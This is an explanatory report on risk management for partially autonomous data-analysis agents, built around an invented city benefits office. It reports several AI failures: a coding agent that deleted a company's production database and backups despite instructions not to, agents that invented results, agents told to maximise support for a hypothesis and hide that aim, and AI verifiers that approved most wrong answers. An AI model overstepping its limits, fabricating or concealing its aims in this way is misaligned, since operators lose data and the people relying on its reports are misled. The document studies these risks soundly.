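# Risk management for partially autonomous AI in data analysis

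## What partial autonomy means in data analysis

A data agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools such as SQL (the standard language for querying databases) and Python to do data work. It takes a request in ordinary language, writes a query or script, runs it, and uses the result to choose the next step. Google and Snowflake sell data agents as part of their data platforms, and OpenAI has built one for its own staff. A data agent is partially autonomous when it carries out steps itself while people design or supervise the workflow and are responsible for the result.

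The vocabulary is unsettled. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition of "AI agent", and even the large developers stress different things: OpenAI the independent completion of tasks, Anthropic a model's control over its own process and tools. For data work, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, offer a formal definition. An agent A takes a task T, raw data D, an environment E (databases, code interpreters, programming interfaces) and language models M, and returns an output O:

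A: (T, D, E, M) → O

The formula is broad enough to cover both an assistant that only suggests a query and a hypothetical "AI data scientist" that works without human help. Luo and colleagues list six differences between data agents and general-purpose ones, among them larger and messier input data, more specialised tools and how errors spread. The way errors spread matters most for risk management. When a general assistant makes a mistake, it usually affects only that answer. In data work, each step uses the output of the previous one, so an early mistake can spread and grow before anyone reads a result.

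### One job, from question to report

Take a city benefits office, invented for illustration, as are all its figures. Its data agent completes about 300 analyses a month across four tasks:

- Task A: answering staff queries from a read-only copy of the case records
- Task B: cleaning and joining the monthly data
- Task C: drafting the overpayment report
- Task D: flagging households for investigation

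Suppose the head of the office wants the overpayment report to answer two questions: how much did we overpay last quarter, and why has the sum gone up?

The agent first has to find the right data. The office keeps two payment tables with nearly identical column names, one showing payments as issued and the other showing them after corrections. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a similar problem on a platform of 70,000 datasets. Finding the right table there can be among the slowest parts of an analysis, because similar tables differ on such points as whether they include logged-out users. OpenAI's agent draws on column names, past queries, notes by staff who know the data, and the code that produces each table.

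The agent next cleans the data, correcting blank fields, impossible dates and households entered twice. Every correction involves a choice. For example, a blank income field may mean that a household had no income or that it didn't return a form, and the overpayment figure depends on which the agent assumes.

The agent then joins payments to household records. To do this, it matches columns that hold the same information under different names and works out which entries refer to the same household. Xu and colleagues list many-to-many joins and unhandled nulls (empty values) among the faults that "can silently invalidate results". If a household has two overpayments and three past addresses on file, a careless join yields six rows and counts each overpayment three times. This is a silent error because the code still runs and returns a total in the usual format.

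To explain the rise, the agent fits a model, such as a regression that estimates how overpayments vary with income changes, household size and processing delays. It also decides what counts as an overpayment, which months to compare and which households to leave out. When a request is vague, OpenAI's agent asks for clarification and, if it gets no reply, uses a default, such as the last seven or 30 days. Using a default keeps the work moving, but it also means that no person made that analytical decision.

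Finally, the agent drafts the text and charts. OpenAI's version summarises its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the query results so readers can check them. The agent rarely completes these steps in a single pass. If a faulty join returns zero rows, for example, it traces the cause and tries again. This helps it catch obvious errors, but it may miss a total that is three times too large if the number looks plausible.

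### The scale from L0 to L5

Agents can vary widely in how much of this job they do on their own. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a six-level scale of autonomy, modelled on the engineering body SAE's levels of driving automation. Luo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the survey, restated the scale in February 2026.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
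|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Nothing | All of the work |
| L1, assistance | Answers questions and suggests code, without touching the data systems | Run, check and combine everything |
| L2, partial autonomy | Queries databases, runs code and adjusts its steps to the results | Design and manage the workflow |
| L3, conditional autonomy | Designs and runs the workflow from a general goal | Supervise, reviewing plans and outcomes |
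| L4, high autonomy | Watches the data continuously, finds problems and takes them up without instructions | Look on, without supervising |
| L5, full autonomy | Invents new methods | Nothing that the work requires |

Levels in the lower half of the scale differ in who designs the workflow and who executes it. Zhu and colleagues represent design as a function π (orchestration) and execution as a function ε. At L1 the person does both and the agent only answers questions. At L2 the person still designs the workflow, but the agent executes it. At L3 the agent does both under human supervision.

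Data cleaning shows how the levels differ. LLMClean, an L1 system in the survey, generates data-quality rules that a user or a conventional cleaning program then applies. CleanAgent, at L2, runs its own cleaning code and revises it based on the results, but within a four-component architecture that its developers designed. At L3, a person would state a goal such as "analyze customer churn" and the agent would work out what data to find, clean, join and model.

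On this scale, "partial autonomy" refers only to L2. This report also uses the term for supervised L3, because an organisation with a capable model can move from L2 towards L3 simply by replacing a detailed procedure with a general goal. There is a practical incentive to do so. Xu and colleagues report that their agent produced worse results with highly prescriptive instructions than with higher-level guidance, because questions of the same general shape differ in their details. This is a company's account of its own product, without measurements, but other organisations will have the same incentive.

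Zhu and colleagues hold that no existing system has fully reached L3, and call the nearest candidates "Proto-L3". These systems mostly rely on predefined operations and cover only part of the data lifecycle. But the standard is high, since a true L3 agent would have to handle everything from tuning a database to writing the report. That breadth matters less for risk management. Supervisors already face the L3 problem of judging a workflow they did not design when an agent plans a single kind of analysis from start to finish.

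The scale is less helpful on responsibility. Luo and colleagues write that "primary responsibility" shifts from people to the agent at L3. This reasonably describes who steers the work, but not who answers for a wrong figure. Zhu and colleagues say that accountability for Proto-L3 systems still lies with people and the design process, not with the agent. The head of the benefits office answers for the overpayment report, whatever level the agent worked at when drafting it.

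### Five roles for the user

"Supervise" can mean anything from editing every plan to glancing at a log, so *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role. It varies only that role and holds constant the model, the tools and the request, which is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

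A user acting as an operator plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it. For example, the agent suggests code completions when the user opens a dataset in a code editor. A user acting as a collaborator shares planning and execution with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, delegates the reading of reports to the agent, does the data analysis, and can take over any part at any time. When the user acts as a consultant, the agent takes the lead. The user comments on the plan, answers questions about which literature to pursue, and can pause the work, but may not be able to edit the plan directly.

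The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent for an action. In the example, the agent chooses and downloads datasets by itself, but prompts the user for an access key or to confirm the report's format. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and receives the report with its analysis and figures complete.

Feng and colleagues also number their levels from 1 to 5, but their numbers don't line up with those for data agents because the two scales measure different things. Suppose the benefits office has written a fixed cleaning procedure that the agent runs overnight, and nobody can intervene except by shutting it down. The agent is at L2 on the data-agent scale because people designed the workflow, but at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale because the user is an observer. An agent that designs a whole analysis and consults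 an analyst at every turn is close to L3 on the first scale and at level 3 on the second, but the numbers match only by coincidence. Saying that an agent "operates at level 3" is therefore of little use without naming the scale.

More broadly, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. They accept that capability matters, but it doesn't determine how much autonomy an agent is given. They see the operator role as well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver role to work with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. An organisation can therefore use the same software with different roles for different tasks.

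### Autonomy, action-space and authority

Autonomy is the agent's freedom to decide how to reach a goal. When the benefits office asks its agent why overpayments rose in March, the agent has high autonomy if it chooses the tables, exclusions and model, and low autonomy if it follows a 14-step procedure. The data and tools may be the same in both cases.

An agent's action-space is the set of data, tools and systems it can technically read, change or send to. Xu and colleagues limited the action-space of OpenAI's data agent so that, however freely the agent plans, an employee can use it to query only tables that employee already has permission to query.

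Authority is what the agent may do without a person's prior approval. Suppose the benefits agent's login allows it to correct payment records, but the office's rules require a caseworker to approve each correction. Making corrections is then within the agent's action-space but outside its authority. The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) uses "authority" to mean action-space, but the distinction is useful because accidents happen when an agent can do something it isn't authorized to do. Action-space depends on permissions and connections, while a limit on authority may be only a sentence in the agent's instructions.

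In spring 2026, that gap allowed a coding agent to delete a software company's live database. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) gives the account of Jeremy Crane, chief executive of the company, PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is used for testing, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It then deleted the production database, despite instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, adds that the agent also deleted the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The evidence is thin, and this was a coding agent rather than a data agent. But the same risk applies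 to any agent with write access, because instructions like these limit its authority without reducing its action-space.

A highly autonomous agent can be safer than a closely instructed one. One agent might work in a sandbox, a closed environment with a copy of the benefits data and no connection to other systems, where it can try 40 models overnight in any order. Another might follow a detailed procedure for correcting addresses, with permission to write to the live records. The sandboxed agent will probably make more mistakes, but the worst it can leave behind is a spoiled copy and a bad draft, and neither hurts anyone until somebody relies on it. The other agent could send a family's payment to the wrong place by misapplying a single step. Similarly, Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of observer-level agents outweigh the benefits in most cases, but think that careful development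 may be justified in a closed environment.

The argument holds only if the sandbox is fully closed and someone checks the draft before using it. Outgoing connections must be blocked too, because a copy of the benefits records is as confidential as the original. The check is needed because the sandbox protects the records from the agent but does not protect a reader from a wrong number.

### Applying the distinctions to the benefits office

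The second condition matters most for task D. To flag households for investigation, the agent needs only to read data and produce a list, so its action-space can be as narrow as in task A, where it answers staff queries. But a wrong flag can send an investigator to the home of a family that has done nothing wrong, while a wrong answer to a colleague may waste an afternoon. Task B carries a different risk because the agent has to write cleaned data, which the overpayment report and the flags may both use. In task C, an error can mislead the people who set the office's policy even if the agent changes no case records.

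Managing these risks involves five functions. Impact assessment is a structured judgement, made before use and repeated later, of who could be harmed, how badly and how likely that is. Access limits restrict the agent's action-space to what the task needs. Human review makes the agent stop at checkpoints until someone approves, and has people check its work for errors. Monitoring tracks what the agent does after deployment, when the data, the model or the way staff use the agent may have changed. Staged authority extends or withdraws the agent's permission to act without approval, one kind of task at a time and on written conditions. For example, the office could let the agent answer staff queries directly while an investigator still examines every household it flags.

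## Wrong results that look right

Human review, monitoring and staged authority all depend on someone noticing when an analysis is wrong. Error messages help only a little, because they appear when a computer can't carry out an instruction, such as a query for a column that doesn't exist. If the instruction is valid but doesn't fit the question, the code still runs and returns a result.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side, which should produce five rows, one for each rank. The agent merged the tables without specifying how to pair their rows, so the merge combined every row of one with every row of the other and produced 25 rows. The resulting table was well formed, and a reader would have had to know how many rows to expect, or notice the repeats, to see the mistake.

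Each entry appears five times in the 25-row table, so a column adds up to five times its true sum. The benefits office's careless join also made totals too high.

Joins can also lose data. An inner join keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables, so if one table has no entries for a year, that year disappears from the result. Yan and colleagues describe a run in which an inner join completed successfully but dropped a year this way without warning.

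### How often agents deliver silent errors

Yan and colleagues audited the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that analyses the files it receives and repeatedly checks its own work. They ran it on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: KramaBench (104 tasks over large, mixed collections of files), DA-Code (500 tasks in data preparation, machine learning and exploratory analysis) and DABStep (450 questions about financial data).

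DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of these (69.8%), it delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no failure. These silent errors made up 41.8% of the results it delivered. It delivered nothing on 84 tasks.

The audit sorts silent errors into five categories, shown here with invented examples from the benefits office.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | The report uses payments as issued instead of corrected payments |
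| Wrong transformation | A join counts each overpayment three times |
| Wrong calculation | The agent divides by the number of payments instead of the number of households |
| Wrong output | The head asks for a figure per district and gets a single total |
| Fabricated or unsupported data | The agent fills a missing month with a made-up figure |

Scope or selection errors were the most common, at 17.6% of delivered results, followed by transformation errors at 12.4%. The other three categories together made up about 12%.

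These rates come from one agent answering difficult test questions, so they don't predict how often an office's agent will be wrong. The audit also covered only runs that scored zero, so it missed errors in answers that earned partial credit. Yan and colleagues don't report who assigned the categories or how often the labellers agreed. The most important finding here, that this agent usually still delivered an answer when it failed, depends less on the labelling.

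### Which decisions go wrong

In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on their Data Agent Benchmark (DAB), which has 104 questions about 17 datasets, each split across several databases. Of the runs that finished with a wrong answer, they attributed 57% to wrong implementation, 31% to a wrong plan and 11% to wrong data selection.

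An implementation error means that the agent had the right data and a sound plan but carried it out incorrectly. In one case, a text pattern meant to find a book's publication year matched part of its ISBN instead. In another, a pattern for "MALE" also matched inside "FEMALE" and mislabelled patients. A wrong plan would fail even if the agent executed it perfectly. For example, to get the average rating for a decade, one agent averaged the books' average ratings when it should have averaged the individual ratings, so a book with three reviews counted as much as one with 3,000. A data selection error means that the agent looked in the wrong place, such as searching a book's description for its language when another column holds it.

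Two authors read 30 failed runs, all from the book review dataset, and defined the types of failure. GPT-5 then labelled 196 failed runs, one for each question that each agent got wrong. When an author checked 30 of these, the human labels matched GPT-5's exactly in 67% of cases, partly in 10% and not at all in 23%. Ma and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 relabel every run, and it attributed 44% to implementation, 42% to planning and 13% to data selection. Data selection was the smallest category with both models, but the gap between planning and implementation almost disappeared with GPT-5.4.

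This appears to conflict with the audit of DS-STAR, in which scope or selection was the largest category. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, tested seven models on 1,514 tasks and also found that when agents had inspected the data, their most common error was selecting the wrong slice of it. Much of the difference is probably due to how the studies define selection. Ma and colleagues count an error as data selection when the agent queries the wrong source. An agent that opens the correct payments table but includes the wrong months has selected the wrong slice, yet under their scheme the error could count as planning or implementation. A reviewer who checks only that the agent used the right table would miss this error.

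Ma and colleagues left open-ended questions, such as "why are my sales going down?", out of DAB because they have no single stable answer. The head of the benefits office asked how much the office overpaid and why the sum had gone up. The second question is open-ended, so DAB's results apply only to the first.

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) tested agents on open-ended questions by asking them to rediscover findings from published machine-learning papers. Most errors arose in planning the research or drawing conclusions, rather than in coding. One task was to find out whether language models show racial bias when they read medical notes. The original study removed every racial indicator from the notes, then added back a single label and compared the results. All the agents skipped the removal step, so they couldn't isolate the label's effect. These agents date mostly from August 2025,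 and current models may do better. But an agent could easily make the same mistake when explaining overpayments, for instance by blaming slow processing without comparing similar households whose claims the office processed quickly.

### How errors add up over dependent steps

A small error rate at each step can produce a large error rate for the whole job. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, gives the standard calculation. If a job has n dependent steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that the whole job succeeds is:

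P = pⁿ

If a job takes 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the agent would get about 36% of jobs right (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Raising the success rate of each step to 99% would raise that to about 82%.

The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is often untrue in data work. Suppose the benefits agent misreads the payments table in 5% of jobs and gets every step wrong in those jobs, but makes no mistakes in the rest. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole job. Agents can also correct their own errors. If the agent fixed half of its errors before moving on, each step would in effect succeed 97.5% of the time, and P would be about 0.60.

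Alenezi calls the formula an upper bound because errors are often correlated and can cascade. But both cases above give a higher success rate than pⁿ, so it isn't an upper bound in general. The true rate can also be lower, for example if later steps become harder as the agent's working history grows. Cascades mainly affect the size of the damage. Once a faulty join has tripled the overpayments, the job has already failed, and the regression that follows makes the error harder to trace.

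It is also unclear what counts as a step. On DAB, GPT-5.5 averaged about 13 tool calls per question and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 30, largely because GPT-5.5 tended to write one large program while Claude ran many small commands. The formula is therefore more useful as a general warning about long jobs than as a forecast for a particular one.

DAB's repeated trials show that an agent's errors can be far from independent. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of questions correctly on a single attempt. If every question were equally hard and every attempt independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 98.5% of the time (1 − 0.43⁵). The actual figure was 70%. The agent got some questions wrong on every attempt, so rerunning an analysis offers limited protection against a silent error.

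### How RADAR checks each operation

Yan and colleagues built RADAR to make some silent errors visible. RADAR is a runtime, the software layer that carries out the agent's operations. A language model interprets the question and plans the analysis, and RADAR records what the agent does and checks some of its choices against the data.

RADAR profiles the files before anyone asks a question. It writes a "Source Card" for each file, recording its structure, sample values and where each part is. The card also records whether the profiler inspected the whole file or stopped at a limit. RADAR groups related files, such as a series with one file per year, so that a search for one can bring up the others.

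A language model breaks each question into the pieces of information needed to answer it. RADAR ranks the file groups separately on each kind of recorded detail, such as file names, columns and values. A group in position r on one ranking gets 1/(κ + r) points, where κ is a positive constant, and RADAR adds up its points across the rankings. This favours groups that rank high on several kinds of detail. The language model then selects from the highest-scoring groups. The agent receives the relevant extracts with their locations and keeps access to every file in the selected groups, including those without an extract.

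The agent then uses eight types of operation. For example, "Scan" loads a table, "Probe" lists the values in a column, "Query" runs SQL and "Answer" submits the result. For a query, the agent must declare the input tables and name the output. RADAR records the output's columns and row count so it can check later operations against them.

Before running a query, RADAR runs a list of checks. It skips any check that doesn't support the query's form of SQL or that needs evidence RADAR doesn't have. If a check finds a conflict, RADAR rejects the query and sends the agent the reason, the evidence and suggested revisions. In the ranking example, it found two inputs of five rows each and no pairing condition, so it rejected the merge before the query could produce the 25-row table. The agent then paired the entries by rank.

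Coverage determines whether RADAR can reject a filter. Suppose an agent filters a table for rows where the country is "United States". Probe has listed every value in the country column, and the only two are "USA" and "Canada". The filter can't match anything, so RADAR rejects the query and returns the two values. Now suppose the agent has seen only a preview of the table, which also shows just "USA" and "Canada". "United States" may appear further down, so RADAR lets the query run.

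Yan and colleagues call a list complete when it has no repeats and exactly as many entries as the column has distinct values, not counting blanks. That number must be above zero and no greater than a set limit. RADAR rejects a missing value only when the list is complete.

If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR inspects the values and join columns and reports what it finds. The agent then decides whether to revise the query, because an empty result may be correct. RADAR can use a language model to repair SQL that fails to run, but it rejects any repair that uses different data sources from the original query, since such a repair could replace a visible failure with a silent error.

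### What RADAR caught and what it missed

On the 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, 28.6% fewer than DS-STAR's 405. It also left fewer tasks without a delivered result (24, compared with 84), so the reduction in silent errors didn't come from withholding more answers.

Most of the improvement was in transformation errors, which fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results. Scope or selection errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% and made up more than half of the remaining silent errors.

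If the country column contains both "USA" and "United States", a filter for "United States" passes the filter check even though it excludes the rows marked "USA". Similarly, the benefits office might classify overpayments as "confirmed" or "estimated". If the head wants both and the agent selects only the confirmed ones, the query still uses a real column and a real value, and nothing in the data conflicts with it. Finding the mistake requires comparing the query with what the head meant.

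Yan and colleagues also removed parts of RADAR to see what each contributed. Silent errors rose from 289 to 409, about the same as DS-STAR's total, when they removed the detailed exploration of sources, and to 377 when they removed the checks, feedback and repair. Giving the agent better evidence about the data therefore mattered at least as much as blocking faulty operations.

These results come from RADAR's own developers, and the main tests used one low-cost model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also tested GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-4.1-mini, but only on KramaBench, where RADAR again scored higher than the alternatives. On DABStep, RADAR's overall accuracy was 52.4%, compared with 32.9% for DS-STAR, but its accuracy on the easy questions was lower, at 80.6% compared with 86.1%. Even with RADAR, 28.1% of delivered results were silent errors. RADAR is a promising design for catching mechanical mistakes,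 but there is no independent evidence yet that it would help the strongest models as much.

### How current models score

The strongest models now do much better on some of these tests. Sourati and colleagues gave each of seven models the same tools and instructions, without extra layers such as RADAR. The table shows each model's percentage score on four benchmarks, which grade answers differently.

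| Model | KramaBench | DataClaw | FDABench reports | HybridDeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 71 | 60 | 61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81 | 72 | 59 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79 | 66 | 46 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 63 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 28 | 28 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 22 | 24 | 19 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21 | 15 | 29 | 6 |

Yan and colleagues cite a study in which human experts scored 76.8% on KramaBench. The top models score slightly higher, although the set-ups may differ. These models score lower on the other three tests, which involve inconsistent company data or require agents to combine databases with documents or web searches.

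GPT-5.5's low score shows how much a model's performance depends on the software around it. On DAB, it ran inside OpenAI's Codex and scored 74% on a set of ten questions adapted from KramaBench. In Sourati and colleagues' set-up, it scored 22% on KramaBench itself, and across all the benchmarks it answered 54% of tasks without opening the data. Across all seven models, answers given without using any tool were right 7% of the time, compared with 44% after the agent had looked at the data.

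*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks closer to the work of a large company. The researchers, who work for TextQL, a company that sells data agents, simulated a food delivery business with a database of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. They then asked agents to make forecasts, set budgets and ban fraudulent accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of 14 models, but it scored at least 95 out of 100 on only 34.8% of tasks and averaged 59.5 points.

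Models often mistook the estimand, the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. In one forecasting task about a simulated company, repeating April's figure of $1.44 million for May could look reasonable but would miss the true value by $1.41 million. The correct method was to find a rule about adjustments to couriers' minimum pay, using six of the 235 tables. The company's records were unusually clean, with no outdated tables or conflicting totals, so a real company's data could be harder to analyse.

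Other scores are hard to interpret. The best result on Spider 2.0-Snow, a test of writing database queries, has risen from 23.8% to 96.7%. But Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the reference queries released with the test, mostly because the people who wrote them had misread the data or its structure. People make silent errors too, and an agent that repeats them can score higher on a benchmark as a result.

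DABStep has no settled ranking of current models. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* no longer accepts new entries on its validated board because a second version of the test is due. NVIDIA's *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) claims first place for the company's agent as of March 2026. *DataSpace* (2026), the official test for that year's KDD Cup data-agent competition, withholds the answers to 350 of its 410 tasks, which makes it harder for developers to tune an agent to the answer key.

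Better models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Sourati and colleagues found that Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Astra rarely gave up, so their failures usually look like ordinary answers. When a planner divided the work among specialist agents and an AI verifier reviewed the results, the verifier still approved 87% of these three models' wrong answers. The models completed more of the steps that the benchmarks expected, but their accuracy fell by five percentage points and they expressed uncertainty less often. A thorough-looking log and a confident answer are therefore weak evidence that an analysis is right.

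A written guide to the data can have a similar effect. Sourati and colleagues gave agents descriptions of the tables and columns and told them to verify every entry. In some runs the strongest models stopped inspecting the data, and their accuracy on those runs fell from 68% to 31%. The guide was rarely wrong. The benefits office could catch this failure by checking the log to confirm that a query produced each figure in the overpayment report, which doesn't require judging the analysis.

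## Sound analyses that disagree

Two analysts can work on the same data without making mistakes and still reach different conclusions, because most questions leave some choices to the analyst. This differs from a silent error, which someone who looks closely enough can show to be a mistake.

In 2018, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same dataset and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). (A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.) The teams' estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from 11% lower than light-skinned players' odds to almost three times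 as high (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*).

The teams used different specifications, where a specification is the full set of choices in one analysis, such as exclusions, variables, model and test. In the referee data, some players have no skin-tone rating, and dropping them changes who is in the comparison. Analysts also choose covariates, the other variables that a model holds constant. If defenders get more red cards than strikers, and skin tone is related to position, adjusting for position changes the estimate. The choice of model also matters because the same referee appears in many records. An analyst who treats those records as unrelated will overstate how precise the estimate is, and may count it as significant when it otherwise wouldn't be.

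Balaji and colleagues examined 204 AI analyses of the referee data to see which choices were associated with a verdict of bias. The method of calculating standard errors, which measure an estimate's precision, had the strongest association, followed by the choice of model and the treatment of missing skin-tone ratings. But the 17 choices on which the analyses differed most predicted only about a quarter of the variation in verdicts. The rest came from smaller choices, combinations of choices or chance.

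Later studies with human teams found similar disagreement. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) describes one in which 73 teams tested a single hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. Another study, with 164 finance teams, took the equivalent of 27 years of work. AI agents can now produce hundreds of analyses in a day or so, which lets researchers test what leads an analyst to a particular answer.

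### Five sets of instructions

Bertran and colleagues gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and left the other choices to them. The three datasets were the referee data, data from an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys. The hypothesis for the surveys was that ideology and policy positions are more closely linked in people who watch more television news.

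The agents ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Each agent received one of five personas, which are instructions about the attitude to take. A separate AI auditor then accepted or rejected each run.

| Persona | Instruction | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Expect the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Standard | No expectation | 23% |
| Positive | Expect the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
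| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Maximise the support by any means, and keep this aim out of the report | 57% |

Runs with the strong confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis much more often than runs with the negative one. The gap was 34 percentage points on the election surveys, 66 on the programming experiment, and in between on the referee data. Bertran and colleagues don't specify whether these gaps include the rejected runs. Support rates differed only modestly between the negative and positive personas, so telling an agent what to expect had much less effect than telling it to search for support.

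Agents that passed the audit also disagreed. On the election surveys, the accepted estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as the number of covariates and whether the agent pooled several elections.

### Why the auditor didn't remove the spread

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as a demanding journal reviewer. It read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output, because in pilot tests some agents had invented their results and others had recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. It scored each run from 0 to 10 on about a dozen criteria, including whether the agent had estimated the right quantity, used a method that suited the study's design, reported uncertainty correctly and drawn a conclusion that followed from its estimate.

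The auditor accepted 3,303 of 4,946 runs (67%). It rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, often for trying many specifications or overstating the findings. Rejecting these runs narrowed the differences between personas.

A question can have many valid specifications with different results. Suppose 100 specifications are valid and 30 of them support the hypothesis. An agent that picks one at random will find support 30% of the time. An agent that tries them all and reports the most favourable will find support every time, and the specification it reports may be as sound as any other. An auditor who checks only whether the reported analysis is valid should accept either agent's analysis.

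A transcript can show which analyses the agent tried, but good analysts also try alternatives, so the auditor must decide how much searching is too much. Even a strict auditor can only reject the run, not recover the answer the agent would have given without the instruction to find support.

The auditor also failed to consistently catch a simpler error. In under 1% of runs, the agent confused the direction of its result, for example by claiming support for the hypothesis when the effect ran the other way. Bertran and colleagues corrected these cases with a fixed rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis. An ordinary program can make this comparison more reliably than a language model.

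### When a belief is enough

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent received a belief and instructions to analyse the data rigorously, but no instruction to find support for the belief. For each of four questions, 20 agents held one view and 20 held the opposing view. The questions were whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight.

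Each agent worked in ten rounds. It fitted ten models per round, reviewed the results and decided what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 models to report. On all four questions, the reported results leaned towards the agents' assigned beliefs.

On the immigration question, Miao and colleagues could compare the agents with 42 human teams, whose members had stated their own views. The gap between the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between the human camps. A smaller gap remained when they shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes.

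In the logs, two agents ran nearly identical simple regressions, and both found that more immigration went with less support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views treated this as a finding. The agent with pro-immigration views suspected that the result reflected other differences between countries, and planned to control for them. Either response is reasonable, but the agents questioned a result only when they didn't expect it.

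Bertran and colleagues found that beliefs had only a modest effect, and repeated searching may explain why the two studies' results differ. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap grew over the ten rounds, and again when the agents chose which model to report. The instructions also reminded the agents of their perspective in every round. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies used different models, questions and prompts.

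Most of these reports passed review. An AI reviewer accepted 137 of 160 (86%). Three people with PhD-level statistical training judged each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three accepted 31 of them (78%). The reviewers saw a summary of the reported specification, about as detailed as in a published paper, but not the other 99 models.

These pass rates need some caution because another AI agent had already repaired the statistical tests where it found faults, so the original analyses may have been weaker. The human reviewers also often disagreed, with their agreement averaging 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But reports from the two sides passed the AI review at similar rates, so the opposing conclusions didn't come from one side doing worse work.

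### Peer review and imitation

Gao and Xiao tested whether agents would come to agree if they reviewed one another's work. They gave ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 to 150 agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, covering its efficiency, two measures of trading costs, volume, volatility and the effect of trades on prices.

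In the first stage, the agents worked alone. Those that measured trading volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares typically found a decline of 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the estimates.

In the second stage, each agent received written reviews from two AI reviewers and revised its report. About 42% of agents changed a measure, but the spread of the middle half of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis.

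In the third stage, the agents read the five top-rated reports and revised again. Among agents that ended up with the same kind of measure, the spread now fell by 80% to 99%. But the agents seem to have copied the examples rather than worked out which measure was better. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

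Agents can also agree because they share habits. All 150 agents estimated a trend with the same basic form of regression. Gao and Xiao modelled their study on an earlier one with human teams, 58% of which used an approach based on relative changes that no agent tried. The instructions may have encouraged the trend method, but if a benefits office ran its agent five times and got five similar answers, the agreement could also come from the agent's habitual choice of method.

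### A leading question about overpayments

For the benefits office's overpayment report (task C), suppose that the records contain these amounts, all invented:

| Kind of overpayment | Previous quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed claimant error, undisputed | $300,000 | $290,000 |
| Confirmed claimant error, under appeal | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Confirmed office error | $70,000 | $50,000 |
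| Estimated, not yet confirmed | $100,000 | $150,000 |

The office has no written rule on whether to count appeals, its own errors or estimated cases. Including or excluding each of these gives eight specifications. Across them, last quarter's total ranges from $290,000 to $550,000, and the change from the previous quarter ranges from an 8% fall to a 16% rise.

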